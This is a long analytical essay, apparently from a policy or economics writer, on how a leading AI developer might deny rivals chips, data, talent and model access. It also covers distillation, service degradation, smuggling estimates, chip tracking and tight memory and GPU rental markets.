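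Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs severalfold, but not tenfold. The gain is probably shrinking. Lambert explains in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that the teacher's answers mostly get the student started in a new field, and that reinforcement learning now contributes more of the final performance. DeepSeek had already shown with R1-Zero, a version of R1, that a model can learn to reason without any worked examples, though its reasoning was less tidy.

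To see what losing distillation might cost a rival, suppose it cuts the compute the rival needs to a third. In the earlier example, the incumbent's compute grows fourfold a year and its efficiency by a factor of *a*. Losing a threefold saving then sets the rival back by

ln 3 / ln(4*a*)

years, which is about five months if *a* is 3 and two and a half if it is 60. Interconnected, a blog unrelated to Lambert's newsletter, similarly expects that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback for Chinese developers. It thinks independent laboratories would suffer most, because large technology companies have data of their own.

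### AI systems in place of researchers

Existing models can also do some of the work of the researchers a rival can't hire. They already write a lot of ordinary software. Besanson cites industry reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 4% of public code changes on GitHub in early 2026. Most of that code had nothing to do with AI research, and the figure doesn't show how much of the work people had to specify or correct.

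In April 2026, Epoch AI described frontier companies' gains from using AI in their own research as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected this to change within a few years. The tools have improved since then, so the gains are probably at least that large now.

A finished model also saves other developers research by showing that something works. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. But Chinese developers such as MiniMax still use most of their compute for experiments, so knowing that something works has not spared them most of the research.

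An AI system that could do a researcher's whole job would need few chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that a developer with as much compute as OpenAI could run millions of AI researchers, which works out at roughly one chip per researcher, or fewer. The rival in the earlier illustration, which needed 200 capable people, could therefore replace them with a few hundred chips.

If AI models could do researchers' work, a rival would still need a good enough model and chips to run experiments. Hiring away every suitable person would do little to stop it, so the incumbent would do better to withhold model access and compute. For now, AI replaces only part of a researcher's job, so the rival still needs people who can choose the problems and judge the results.

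### Giving competitors worse service

An incumbent that sells access to its AI model can hinder a rival without cutting it off, by serving it slowly, limiting how much text each request may contain, or withholding useful features. Besanson models a company that sells this kind of access and also competes with its customers through its own app.

Suppose a model's owner slightly degrades the service it sells to competing apps, and those apps lose 1,000 customers. If 400 of them move to the owner's app and each brings in $100 of profit, the owner gains $40,000. But the owner also loses access fees when some competitors close or switch to another model. Degrading the service is profitable if the lost fees come to $30,000, but not if a good alternative leads more competitors to switch and the loss rises to $60,000.

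In Besanson's model, the owner gives its own app better service than its competitors' apps get if

*α* × *m* × *S* × [(1 − *S*) + *s*] > *p* × *ρ* × *η* / *q*

The left side is the value of the customers the owner wins, where *α* is the fraction of an app's quality that depends on the AI model, *m* is the owner's profit margin on its app, *S* is that app's market share, and *s* is each competitor's market share. The right side is the fees the owner loses, where *p* is the price of access, *ρ* is the probability that a competitor buys it, *q* is the quality of service the competitor gets, and *η* is how strongly the competitor's decision to buy depends on that quality.

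A high access price protects competitors that use the model, because the model's owner loses more when they leave. They are also safer if they can easily switch to another model. The owner has the strongest reason to discriminate against them when its own app is very profitable and customers care a lot about the quality of the underlying model.

However, the condition measures a gap in service, and the owner can create one by improving its own app. In the brackets, (1 − *S*) comes from that improvement, and only *s* comes from making competitors' service worse. If the owner has 40% of the market and each competitor has 5%, improvement accounts for 0.60 of the 0.65. Much of the discrimination in the model could therefore be the owner improving its own app.

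The danger grows once customers depend on one supplier. In a companion essay, Besanson and Marcelo Celani discuss the worry that owners will be "open early / closed late", offering generous access until customers have built products around it. In the formal version, the owner then worsens the service until a competitor is barely willing to stay. If the competitor could earn $5 million with another model but would spend $1 million to switch, the owner can push the competitor's profit down to $4 million.

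The model has only one supplier of AI, although Besanson counts three major ones in the business market. The competitors in the model make apps, whereas a rival laboratory wants to build its own AI. Several of the parameters are judgements, and none are statistical estimates.

The paper's results for particular companies also don't follow from its formulas. With costs at their baseline value, the quality of service the owner gives its own app is *α* × *m* × *S* × (1 − *S*). Besanson sets *α* at 0.8 and *m* at 0.4 for Google, so this quality can't exceed 0.08 at any market share. Yet he reports that it is about 0.27 higher for Google's own app than for competitors, whose quality would then have to be negative. The trade-off between customers and fees still makes sense, but the company figures deserve no weight.

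### Withholding the best model

The owner can also sell an ordinary model to everyone and reserve a better one for itself and chosen partners. Besanson treats this case separately, using the capability gap between the two models (as a fraction of the better model's capability) and the share of paying customers who can't use the better one. He argues that the owner gains more from exclusion as either number rises, as long as the other is above zero, and that competition among ordinary models doesn't erode this advantage.

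His proof includes the customers who move to the owner's app but not the fees the owner could have earned by selling the better model. An owner that expected large fees would release the model. The owner's advantage would also end if another company released an equally good one.

Besanson's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to only about a dozen partners in April 2026 because it could find security flaws. The partners included Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic published its reasons and promised a wider release once it had safeguards. Besanson therefore thinks the restriction meets his conditions for a legitimate safety measure. But a restriction adopted for safety still keeps a rival from training on the model's answers.

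Withholding a model is the surest way to stop distillation, because rivals can't copy answers they don't see. The owner can still use the model to write training data and help its own researchers. But withholding everything is expensive. Besanson cites an estimate that Anthropic's annual revenue was running at $30 billion in March 2026, with about 80% coming from business customers and paid access for developers. Giving up that 80% for a year would cost about $24 billion in revenue. If this delayed a rival by the two and a half to five months calculated above, each month of delay would cost roughly $5 billion to $10 billion. The net cost would be lower, because Anthropic would save on running costs and could put the chips to other uses, but it would still be very large.

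Refusing to serve only the developers that distill its models would cost an incumbent very little. If those developers would have paid $2 million to $6 million for their tokens, the incumbent would lose at most about $2.5 million in fees for each month it delayed a rival. But it would have to identify those customers, and the rival must have no other model to distill.

### Refusals so far

The clearest refusals have involved programming tools that competitors were acquiring. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude at short notice, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He added that Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to serve customers who would stay. OpenAI's deal fell through, another company bought Windsurf, and Claude returned to the product.

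OpenAI made a similar decision in August 2026 about Cursor, another programming tool. It will stop supplying its models to Cursor in November, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). SpaceX, whose chief executive Elon Musk also runs a competing AI business, had bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion. OpenAI said it couldn't be sure that SpaceX would respect its contract.

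Anthropic and OpenAI each sell their own programming tool, so a customer who wants Claude or GPT can get it directly. Refusing to supply another company's tool therefore costs them less, because they recover some of the lost sales. Neither refusal left a programming tool without AI, since other companies' models were available.

Owners also restrict what customers may do with the answers. Interconnects says the terms for paid access have long prohibited distillation for competitive purposes. American academics and small developers worried about this in 2022 and 2023, but their worry faded in 2024, and no owner has acted against a smaller model builder. Terms cost almost nothing to write, but they stop only a rival that obeys them or expects the owner to enforce them.

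### Open-weight models as the main leak

A rival that can't use a closed model can download an open-weight one, and the best of these are only about four months behind the best closed models. Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories have released open systems, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, that are competitive with leading American models on benchmarks at a much lower cost.

These models also work as teachers. Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the later training of its Inkling model, according to *America's Open-Model Paradox* by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. The firm notes that this was legal, whereas the terms for GPT and Claude prohibit using those models this way. The rival may not need the strongest model as its teacher. natolambert reports that the best results often come from a smaller, unexpected model, and that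 researchers have struggled to improve their open training recipes with the strongest ones. An open-weight teacher also makes the original form of distillation possible again, because the student can train on the teacher's full probabilities.

A developer can't take back a model it has released for download. It can delete the download page or change the licence on the next version, but copies remain on other people's computers. Even a model with 100 billion parameters fits on an ordinary hard drive.

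New releases are easier to stop. Epoch AI describes how developers keep changing their minds about releasing models openly. Meta argued for open models in 2024, then moved towards closed ones, and by April 2026 reportedly planned to release open versions eventually. Alibaba has shown signs of releasing fewer open models, while Baidu opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's success. If every developer stopped open releases tomorrow, a rival would still have models about four months behind the frontier. After a year, those models would be about sixteen months behind if nobody improved them.

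To bring this about, an incumbent would have to persuade every developer with a strong open model, in several countries, to stop releasing it. If even one continued, anyone could copy its model. A government could ban releases at home, and Fortune reports fears in the industry that Washington will restrict open models, but an American ban would not stop Moonshot or DeepSeek from releasing theirs.

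Open-weight models also limit what the owner of a closed model can do with it. In Besanson's terms, they raise *η*, because a badly treated competitor can move to a free model. The competitor still needs chips to run that model, train a student model and carry out experiments, so existing models replace data and some research labour much better than they replace compute.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

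Most developers get open-weight models from Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. In September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. It promised that Hugging Face would keep accepting models from every developer and that users would not need Nvidia chips.

Nvidia doesn't own Hugging Face yet. NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the deal should close in the first half of 2027. It also reports that the Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, and how Nvidia might use the site to harm its rivals.

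Nvidia has a good reason to keep its promise because open-weight models give more companies a use for its chips. Jon Peddie Research adds that closing the site to others would destroy what makes it worth buying. Nvidia could instead make models run especially well on its own hardware. That would hurt AMD or Google more than a new AI laboratory, unless the laboratory had been forced to use AMD's or Google's chips.

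Even a hostile owner could do little to keep existing models from a rival. Users already have copies of them, and developers could post new releases elsewhere. The owner could make models harder to find and slower to download, but this would inconvenience a student or a small company much more than a laboratory that can afford to train a frontier model.

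## How visible the diversion of each input is

An incumbent that withholds an input needs to know whether the rival is getting it anyway. It may also prefer that neither the rival nor a competition authority notices the withholding. These aims can conflict. When a government publishes a ban on chip exports, customs officers, suppliers and journalists know what to look for, but the target also learns of the ban and can stock up or retaliate.

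### A rival that needs 100,000 chips and one that needs 100

Whether an outsider can see a project depends largely on its size. Suppose one rival needs 100,000 AI chips and another needs 100. The table assumes that each chip costs $50,000, including its share of a server, and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. The price is in line with a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s that appears in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The last row uses the made-up model with 100 billion parameters.

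| | 100,000 chips | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $5 billion | $5 million |
| Power | 140 megawatts | 140 kilowatts |
| Share of all AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 | 0.5% | 0.0005% |
| Time to train the made-up model | Under 2 days | Nearly 5 years |

The large rival uses as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes. It has to negotiate with a power company, find very large buildings and place orders that suppliers and investors will talk about. Barnett suggests that satellite images, analysis of power infrastructure and supply-chain records could help reveal hidden chips without an on-site inspection. The small rival's chips could fit into a few cabinets and use less electricity than some supermarkets. Sastry and colleagues rated compute as highly detectable, but they were referring to clusters of thousands of chips. They advise governments to leave small-scale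 computing alone, partly to protect privacy.

An incumbent may not need to find a small rival, because the rival would take years to train even a modest model. That could change as methods improve. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, then in three years 100 chips will do the work that takes 100,000 today. At threefold a year, reaching that point will take a little over six years.

Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but that only a few chips can run it. So an incumbent can concentrate on large sites if it wants to stop a rival from training a model, but would have to find nearly every chip to stop people from using an existing one.

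Purchases can also give a project away. If each order has a chance *p* of coming to the incumbent's attention, the chance that *k* orders all escape notice is

(1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose the large rival places 100 orders of 1,000 chips each and the small one places a single order. If each order has a 1% chance of being noticed, the large rival has a 37% chance of going unnoticed and the small one a 99% chance. If the chance per order is 5%, the figures are 0.6% and 95%. This calculation assumes that the orders are independent. In practice, one broker may handle many of them, which makes it more likely that they all escape notice. But an investigator who notices one can then often trace the rest.

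The known smuggling cases partly fit this pattern. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists a dozen cases in which people allegedly diverted chips to China, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two large cases account for 89% of the total, while the smallest involves a college student and six chips. Large schemes may be easier to find, or they may account for most of the diverted chips. We can't tell which from the list, because it includes only schemes that were discovered.

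### Estimates of the chips smuggled to China

American export controls offer the best evidence of how much diversion a powerful state can miss. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It simulated two smuggling routes many times, drawing uncertain quantities such as order size at random from plausible ranges. As a separate check, it found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable.

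In April 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of smuggling for the whole period to the end of 2025, using two methods. The export-side method started with the alleged cases, discounted them for claims that might be false or exaggerated, and scaled the result up for smuggling that never came to light. Epoch estimated that 25% of smuggling comes to light, with a range of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives the top of the range as 60%). This method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

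That range comes mostly from uncertainty about the detection rate. A total of 530,000 H100-equivalents at a detection rate of 25% means about 130,000 were detected. If the rate were 10%, the same number detected would imply a total of 1.3 million, and if it were 80%, about 160,000. Epoch AI based its 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

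On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of sellers by the estimated volume per seller, then added an allowance for chips that never pass through a seller. This gave a median of about 700,000. Combining the two sides produced a final estimate of 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. The estimate doesn't include chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

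Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI reports that a ChinaTalk analyst estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. But ChinaTalk's estimate started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI also took much of its method for the Chinese side from CNAS, so the agreement among the three is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

If 25% is about right, investigators and journalists learn of one in four smuggled chips, often too late to matter for foreclosure. Epoch AI points out that detection is easier than interception, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. But ten thousand chips could train the hypothetical model in about seventeen days, so prosecutors who trace them a year later can punish the smugglers but can't stop the rival from training its model.

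Noticing an order in time may not be enough to stop it either. The $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia's staff, but Epoch AI still lists its 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled.

A better-funded enforcement agency might detect more diversion. CNAS calculates that smugglers in just three reported cases probably made about $140 million in profit, while the US export-control agency had about $55 million a year for enforcement.

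### Tracking chips after they are sold

Barnett thinks new chips are much easier to track than those already sold. A few factories make them, so a government could count them as they leave. Once sold, they pass to owners in many countries, and smuggled chips may have no formal record. Barnett therefore recommends restricting small buyers' direct purchases and letting them rent from large data centers instead.

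In one of the two large cases on Epoch AI's list, a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it inventoried the company's sites. The inventory showed that the other 50,000 were unaccounted for, but not where they were. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and Epoch AI says it's possible that none did.

A chip that reports its own location would narrow this gap. In one design, a server at a known place sends the chip a request and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply after two milliseconds means the chip is at most about 200 kilometers away. Network delays loosen this limit because they make the chip seem farther away than it is. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites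 an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from most of China, but not to reliably distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait.

American law did not yet require such tracking in early December 2026. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a tracking or inventory system for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed that bill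 every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law.

The Chip Security Act may be weaker than it sounds. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), lets the Commerce Department choose among about four kinds of mechanism, including periodic on-site audits, and gives the department up to a year to impose one. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice.

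The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require advanced chips to have a valid licence before they could connect.

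Nvidia has since moved some way towards tracking. On 30 November, it said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free tool for verifying the location and identity of chips. It also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia hasn't given a start date. The tool monitors more than 100,000 chips, which probably provide about 1% or less of the world's AI computing power. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that the number of chips covered doesn't show how well the tool prevents diversion.

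A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese developer can rent a chip in Malaysia that never leaves its permitted building. Since 19 November, Commerce Department rules have addressed this by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. An American reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that honest buyers who had already passed background checks now faced additional compliance requirements. Finding out who uses a chip means checking customers as well as hardware, and there can be far more customers than data centers.

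### Data leaves a trace only in its owner's records

An owner can notice a missing chip by counting, but copied text stays where it was, so its owner can detect the copying only from a record of who requested it. A website's operator can log visits from a rival's crawler but won't see anyone pass the text on afterwards. An open-weight model is no easier to track once someone has downloaded it.

The owner of a closed model has much better records, because every request goes through its own servers or those of a partner. Anthropic's disclosure in February 2026 covered more than 16 million exchanges by three Chinese developers. A later report accused at least seven, with much larger totals, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The largest figures were:

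| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | June and July |

These four totals add up to almost twelve times the February figure. Distillation may have grown that much, or Anthropic may have become better at spotting it. The periods also differ, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the trend.

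Alibaba's campaign peaked at almost three million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Lambert's estimate for the earlier campaigns works out at roughly 9,000 to 24,000 tokens per exchange. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long, the peak day would have produced about 27 to 73 billion tokens. Four billion are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, so at that rate Anthropic would have had one to four hours to stop the campaign before it collected that many. R1 is an old model, and a developer that wants a wide range of skills needs more text, but the time available is still very short compared with the months it takes to build a data center.

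The American government has made similar accusations. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six developers of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy. Anthropic's list includes all of them except StepFun, and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime. Some difference is to be expected, since each model's owner sees only the requests made to its own models.

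China rejects the accusations, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in making them. Its figures cover only the exchanges it could attribute, so the share it missed is unknown. Some copying may never look unusual in an owner's logs. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that foreign developers have bought records of other people's conversations with models, which makes the practice hard to stop entirely.

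An owner that spots distillation can at least close the accounts immediately, without the court order or help from foreign customs that it might need to recover a smuggled chip. But the rival keeps the copied answers and may turn to an easier target. According to Infobae, Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, found the defences too strong and moved to the older Opus 4.6.

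### Researchers are easy to see, but their knowledge is not

A well-known researcher's change of employer rarely stays secret for long. The old employer knows at once, and others learn of it from online profiles, the press or the author list of the researcher's next paper. An incumbent can track these moves at almost no cost.

An outside observer can't see what a researcher tells her new colleagues. An hour's conversation about which experiments failed could save a rival a great deal of compute, and she could have that conversation without changing jobs.

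Barnett argues that a government might find it hard to recruit top researchers into a secret program without anyone noticing, because so few people can meaningfully advance the frontier. The risk of detection also rises with each hire, as it does with each order of chips. If outsiders have a 2% chance of noticing each hire, a project that recruits ten people has about an 82% chance of going unnoticed, while one that recruits 200 has about a 2% chance.

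In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded from their silence alone that they were secretly working on a bomb, though he could tell little about how far they had got.

This would be harder in AI, where companies keep much of their research private and a year without publications is not unusual. Barnett's argument also applies mainly to top researchers. The leading companies employ thousands of people, many of them unknown to outsiders, and a rival that only wanted to follow the frontier closely could manage with less famous staff. A state that already employs capable people may not have to recruit at all. So outsiders would probably notice a secret attempt to overtake the leaders, but they might not notice one to stay a year behind them.

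Barnett also considers having a government track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. He recognises that this would fail if the researchers moved to a country that refused to cooperate, and would matter much less if AI systems could do the research. A company can't compel its former employees to attend such interviews. It can see that they have joined a rival, but usually can't do much about it.

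### How visible the denial itself is

The least visible way to deny a rival chips is for suppliers to serve other customers first. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory are effectively sold out, so they will tell a newcomer that none is left. The newcomer cannot know from that answer whether the memory has really run out or the supplier has saved its last batch for a larger customer that asked it to.

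The Gain AI Act would have imposed this kind of priority openly, by giving American companies first claim on AI chips before suppliers could sell them to China. Eastland recounts that Nvidia, with White House support, led a successful lobbying effort to strip it from the 2025 defence bill. A supplier could apply the same priority to its own orders without a vote, and outsiders might never find out. eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* claims that Nvidia had already limited the share of chips that foreign cloud companies could rent out for Chinese AI, but it gives no figure and names no source, so the claim may not be true.

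Slower service is easier to detect, because a customer of an AI model makes thousands of requests and can time every one. Suppose responses normally take ten seconds, with a standard deviation of two seconds, and the model's owner slows a rival's by half a second. The rival could probably detect the difference with a standard statistical test comparing about 250 of its own requests with 250 of another customer's. A chipmaker might decide on a customer's allocation only once a quarter, which leaves the customer far too few decisions to test for a pattern. But timings don't show why a model's service is slower, and the owner could blame a shortage of chips, as Anthropic partly did when it cut off Windsurf.

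Acquisitions and published bans are much harder to hide. Large mergers need approval from competition authorities, which is how those authorities came to scrutinize Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm. The Justice Department is already asking questions about Hugging Face. Export controls have to name the products and destinations they cover so that exporters can obey them. Anthropic publishes the regions where it doesn't offer Claude, and the campaigns it disclosed in February broke those restrictions as well as its terms of service.

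Publicity can provoke retaliation. Chinese officials have promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses accusations of distillation to contain Chinese AI, and a quiet refusal gives them much less to respond to. But an incumbent can keep a refusal quiet only if few suppliers are involved. Suppose each supplier it asks to turn a rival away has a 5% chance of revealing the request. If the incumbent asked three memory makers, the chance that all of them would keep the secret is 86%. If it had to ask 36 cloud companies, the chance would fall to 16%, and it might do better to get a government to impose a public ban.

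Secrecy also ends once a competition authority investigates, because the authority can demand contracts and emails that customers never see. An incumbent that buys chips for its own use may therefore be safer than one that relies on secrecy.

A rival that couldn't get the 100,000 chips it needed would at least know it, and could afford lawyers to investigate the reason, while a rival that needed only 100 could rent them elsewhere and would have little reason to investigate.

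## What tying up each input has cost

Several companies have already tied up large amounts of chips, data or talent, mostly for their own use. A rival that can't get those inputs is delayed just as long whatever the buyer's motive, so these purchases give some idea of what deliberate foreclosure would cost.

### OpenAI's memory agreements

On 1 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced partnerships with Samsung and SK Hynix, which planned to expand memory production for its Stargate data centers, with a target of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. Analysts put that at roughly 40% of world supply, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy*. *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026) puts the two companies' combined capacity in February 2026 at about 1.3 million wafers a month, so the target was about 70% of that capacity.

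The agreements were only letters of intent, which did not oblige OpenAI to buy or the memory makers to deliver. A South Korean presidential adviser said OpenAI wanted the 900,000 wafers in 2029, by which time the factories would have grown.

Even so, the rest of the market took the announcement seriously. DRAM stocks fell from nine and a half weeks of demand in July 2025 to three by early December. Micron then said it would close Crucial, its consumer memory brand, to serve larger AI customers. By February 2026 DRAM prices had risen by more than 600%, according to Burch's figures. But prices had started to climb in September, before the announcement, when Micron raised its own by 30%. Other large buyers were also placing orders for 2026, so it is hard to say how much of the increase OpenAI caused.

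Later events suggest the shortage did not depend on OpenAI. In March 2026, OpenAI and Oracle scrapped plans to expand their main data center in Abilene, Texas. The Deep Dive reported an analyst's view that memory prices would ease if OpenAI cut back, but the shortage got worse. The Tribune's *Altman turns to Samsung, SK as AI expansion faces chip supply challenges* reported that by late October, Samsung had sold all its high-bandwidth memory for 2027, and SK Hynix said its output through 2029 was already under contract or in negotiation. SK Hynix's customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply.

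Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in Korea again that weekend. He brought his head of hardware and met about 50 Samsung executives, then the chairman of SK, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. Nobody announced a supply contract. Meanwhile, SK had been pursuing agreements with Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nearly $1 trillion in deals* values these at $750 billion in total, though much of that is for things other than memory. OpenAI's letters therefore didn't stop Anthropic, its closest competitor, from negotiating with the same supplier.

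Burch suspects that OpenAI wanted the shortage. She calculates that a 10-gigawatt Stargate would need about 3 million memory wafers, less than 30% of the 10.8 million that OpenAI would receive in a year. She suggests that OpenAI might be using the surplus to keep memory out of phones and laptops, where people could run AI models without paying OpenAI. But her inputs, 3 million circuit boards at half a wafer each, come to 1.5 million wafers, which would make the surplus larger.

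The comparison is still weak evidence of intent. It compares a single construction project with a yearly flow that might begin in 2029, and it treats a target as a contract. OpenAI could have been asking for more than it expected to get, as buyers do in a shortage. Burch herself presents the motive as a hypothesis.

If a letter of intent did frighten other buyers into hoarding, it would raise rivals' costs without the buyer paying anything. It would also encourage suppliers to expand. SK Hynix has told its equipment makers that it plans to go from about 550,000 DRAM wafers a month to roughly a million by 2030 or 2031, according to Tech Times' *SK hynix DRAM Capacity Roadmap Revealed* (2026). Installation in the first of six new cleanrooms should begin in February 2027. Each cleanroom adds 60,000 wafers a month, and the sixth should be running by the first half of 2030. Lee (2026), in *Samsung,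 SK hynix dramatically scaling up HBM production to meet rising demand*, expects Samsung's next plant to open in 2028. High-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so these plants will relieve AI developers more slowly than the wafer counts suggest.

Most of the damage so far has fallen on companies that don't build AI. Tom's Hardware's *Electronics manufacturers set up memory 'war rooms'* describes staff at small manufacturers searching eBay and buying memory in batches of five to 12 units. But money doesn't guarantee supply for frontier developers either. A portfolio manager claimed that Elon Musk offered Samsung a long-term contract and financial backing for new factories, and that Samsung's chairman replied that everyone else was offering the same.

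AI developers also pay more for the memory they do get. Memory makes up about a third of data-center spending, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's Altman meets Samsung executives as chip crunch deepens*. TrendForce expects the average price of high-bandwidth memory to rise by 121% in 2027. If the price of all the memory in a data center rose by that much and nothing could replace it, the data center would cost about 40% more.

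### Prepaid clouds and rising chip rents

The market for rented chips has tightened in much the same way. A one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, using the same firm's data, reports a 60% rise over the twelve months to October 2026, which would bring the $1.70 price to about $2.70. A separate index quoted in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* shows the H100 up 35% since January 2026 and the H200, a similar chip with more memory, up 160%.

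The H100 went on sale in 2022, and its rent didn't collapse when better chips arrived, though most observers had expected it to. This is partly because large AI developers kept renewing their contracts for H100s and H200s while they waited for newer clusters, so those chips never came back on the market. Some of the renewals run to 2028.

Nothing suggests that they tied up this capacity to exclude anyone. Anthropic was so short of computing power in spring 2026 that its service kept failing. A company in that position uses every chip it rents, so keeping those chips from rivals adds almost nothing to its costs. Other companies have signed for more capacity than they expect to need because they fear running short. That is closer to hoarding, but some have had to resell the surplus, which makes the chips available to newcomers again.

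The terms have changed even more than the price. Cloud companies used to rent out clusters without a long commitment, but they now ask for multiyear contracts, often with up to 30% paid in advance and sometimes with a guarantor. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three, according to Tunguz (2026). *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) identifies only a few neoclouds that still offer one-year contracts, some of which require full payment up front.

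A long minimum contract hurts a small developer far more than a 60% increase in rent. In 2025, one startup needed 120 chips for a two-month training run, which would cost about $410,000 at $2.35 per chip per hour. A three-year minimum at the same rate would bring the bill to $7.4 million, and a 30% deposit alone would be $2.2 million, more than five times the price of the run. A developer that needs chips continuously for three years loses little by signing such a contract.

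### How small developers found chips anyway

The startup with the two-month run was backed by Y Combinator, which invests in hundreds of young companies. The startup couldn't find a suitable contract, so Y Combinator set up a cluster for all its startups, which opened in July 2026, at least half a year later. Other venture-capital firms now reserve clusters and rent them to the companies they invest in, or guarantee those companies' contracts. By pooling many short projects, an investor can keep a cluster busy for three years even when none of its startups could do so alone.

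Brokers have also looked for unused chips. San Francisco Compute, which inspects data centers and rents out their capacity, found AI servers running in what looked like a converted chicken coop. Some startups have settled for suppliers with weak security or unreliable equipment. Arcee, which develops open models, arranged to get both money and computing power from one partner, but the deal collapsed when the partner's data center was late.

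All of this helps with small and medium-sized training runs, but it won't supply the tens of thousands of connected chips that a frontier run needs, because small, makeshift sites don't have that many.

Nvidia is trying to bring small customers back into the market. It promises some cloud companies a minimum income from their chips for about six years, which lets them borrow without first signing a giant customer. In return, it takes a share of any rent above the minimum. In an example from Nishball and colleagues, a chip earns $6.75 an hour in the first year, the guaranteed minimum is $3.68, and Nvidia takes 40% of the difference, or $1.23. An incumbent that reserved the capacity of today's cloud companies would therefore also have to reserve the capacity of new ones that Nvidia is helping to finance.

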